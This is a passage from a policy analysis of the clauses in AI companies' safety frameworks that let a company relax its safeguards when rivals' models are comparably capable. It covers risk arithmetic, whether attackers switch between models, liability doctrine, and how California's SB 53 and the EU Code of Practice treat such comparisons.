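| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For biological and similar weapons, a world without generative AI | The company may lower security if public models are as capable and less secure |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the disaster would happen without this particular model | It can keep Meta's model below the critical threshold |
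| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models | It can reduce the uplift that Microsoft attributes to its own model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The policy leaves this unclear |

OpenAI's five conditions are that it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to back this up. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it was still applying the framework to Astra.

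The fourth condition stops two companies with the same clause from lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may go below the other. It gives little protection when a third company has no such clause. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse and a careless rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be the more protective of the two, so the condition about overall risk is almost the only limit on such a drop.

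A more basic problem with Meta's test is that two equally dangerous models can both stay below the critical threshold, because without one of them, the other could still enable the disaster. Meta's release policy therefore has the same flaw as judging attack routes one at a time. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

A gradual decline would be easier to notice if companies stated the most risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, though the assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite. A post-AI comparison is much more dangerous in a policy that doesn't define its risk tolerance, because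 no fixed limit would eventually stop the company.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the February revision a mixed review. It says that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it would not keep, but warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Would attackers really switch?

To use one of these clauses properly, a company has to establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold. It would know less about a competitor's model, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret.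 If a company had an 80% chance of being right about the rival's abilities and an independent 80% chance of being right about its safeguards, it would have a 36% chance of being wrong about at least one of them.

Even with the facts right, the conditions that Williams and colleagues set for misuse, on awareness, switching and combined use, must also hold.

A developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's can help many more attackers, simply because some of them don't know about the rival. Suppose 200 people want help with an attack. Eighty know of an obscure model that will give it, and the other 120 try only the most famous chatbot, which refuses. If the famous chatbot's owner relaxes its safeguards to match the obscure model's, the number of people who get help rises from 80 to 200. Even people who know of another model may find it hard to switch, especially from a chatbot on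 a website to an open-weight model they must set up themselves.

An attacker can be more likely to succeed with two models than with either one alone, even if the models are equally capable overall. Suppose an attack has two steps. The rival's model gives a 50% chance of success at the first step and 10% at the second, while the company's own model gives 10% at the first and 50% at the second. An attacker with only one of the models succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker with both can use the better model for each step and succeeds 25% of the time, so adding the second model makes the risk five times as high.

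The conditions concern people who choose a model in order to do harm. Accidents are different because their victims aren't looking for the most dangerous product. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, its users are no safer because a rival's chatbot is equally bad. The harm grows with the number of people exposed, and a company that relaxes its safeguards exposes more people.

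### When every developer is one of several

Some critics want companies to stop using marginal risk as an excuse altogether. They compare AI developers to a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Nobody would accept that risk just because a second laboratory was equally careless.

The conclusion is right, but a proper calculation of marginal risk also supports it. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. With two, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is 21.4%. The second laboratory therefore adds 10 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, so it can't claim that its contribution is small.

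The critics also object that if ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, together they add about ten, and that a company can make any increase look small by taking shorter steps. Both are problems of the post-AI baseline in the earlier table. The critics further object that with only three to ten developers at the frontier, each one's share of the total risk should be between a third and a tenth, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction is still unacceptable.

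One can reply to this last point with deliberately grim numbers. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build it decides the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe enough. The chance that somebody builds it is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28%. With only two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. The third reckless developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

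The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor excuse for all three developers. Each could truthfully say that the risk would fall by only 2.88 points if it alone stopped. Those reductions add up to 8.64 points, yet if all three stopped, the whole 89.28 would disappear. The first developer to start added 72 points and the second 14.4, so the third's contribution looks small mainly because the other two left so little room for the risk to rise.

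This excuse is weaker when the risks are smaller. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. A developer therefore has the strongest excuse under this argument when the total danger is greatest.

The figure of 2.88 also holds only if the third developer's withdrawal doesn't change what the other two do. If it lowered each one's chance of building the system from 80% to 70%, the risk would fall by 7.4 points. It could fall much further if the withdrawal led to an agreement or a law.

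People who work at safety-minded companies often argue instead that their company improves the odds. To test this with the same example, suppose the third developer has a better than 10% chance of making its AI safe, and all three are equally likely to be first. Its presence lowers the total risk if that chance exceeds about 19%. This is a coherent reason to take part in the race, even for people who wish there were no race. But the company has to estimate its own advantage over its rivals, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a third competitor makes the other two hurry.

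### Harm that would have happened anyway

The discussion so far has been about what a developer's choice would change. A court or a victim may ask instead whether the developer did wrong. It may have done wrong even if its choice changed nothing, just as a gunman who murders someone is still a murderer if a second gunman would otherwise have killed the victim.

Williams and colleagues discuss a case in which several companies do contribute. A worker develops a fatal cancer after a career at five asbestos mines, none of which provided protection. Exposure at any two of the mines would have been enough to cause it. The usual *but-for test* asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. All five companies would escape liability under this test, because each can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions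 abandon the test in such cases and hold each company liable.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each mine a degree of responsibility of 1/4, because its own precautions would have changed the outcome only if three of the other four mines had also protected the worker.

An AI company may have a weaker excuse than the mines. If an attacker used only the company's model, the rival's model could have contributed to the harm but didn't, like a sixth mine where the worker never took a job. The company's position is even worse if it removed a safeguard it once had, because it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the danger. It is uncertain how courts would apply this to AI, and the answer will vary between countries.

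The counterfactual still matters. If a chemist stops selling an ordinary cleaning fluid because one buyer in a million might misuse it, the other buyers are inconvenienced, and the misuser can still buy it if the shop next door sells it. Most people would not blame the chemist for keeping it in stock. The excuse that the other shop sells it too gets weaker as the possible harm gets worse, and also if the two shops could easily agree to ask for identification.

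### The baselines in law

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). So when a developer assesses the risk of information its model provides, it can compare the model with a textbook but not with a rival's chatbot.

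That exclusion does not address a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. The law also lets each developer set its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that relaxed its safeguards under a clause in its published framework could probably argue that it had complied, if it met the clause's conditions.

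The document that contains the clause may also matter. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal obligations in California and Europe, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

In the European Union, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. Williams and colleagues find that the code appears to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights from theft. They find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for safeguards against misuse.

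There is good reason to treat model theft differently from the removal of safeguards. A thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. But a company that removes the safeguards from a popular chatbot also helps people who would never have downloaded the free model.
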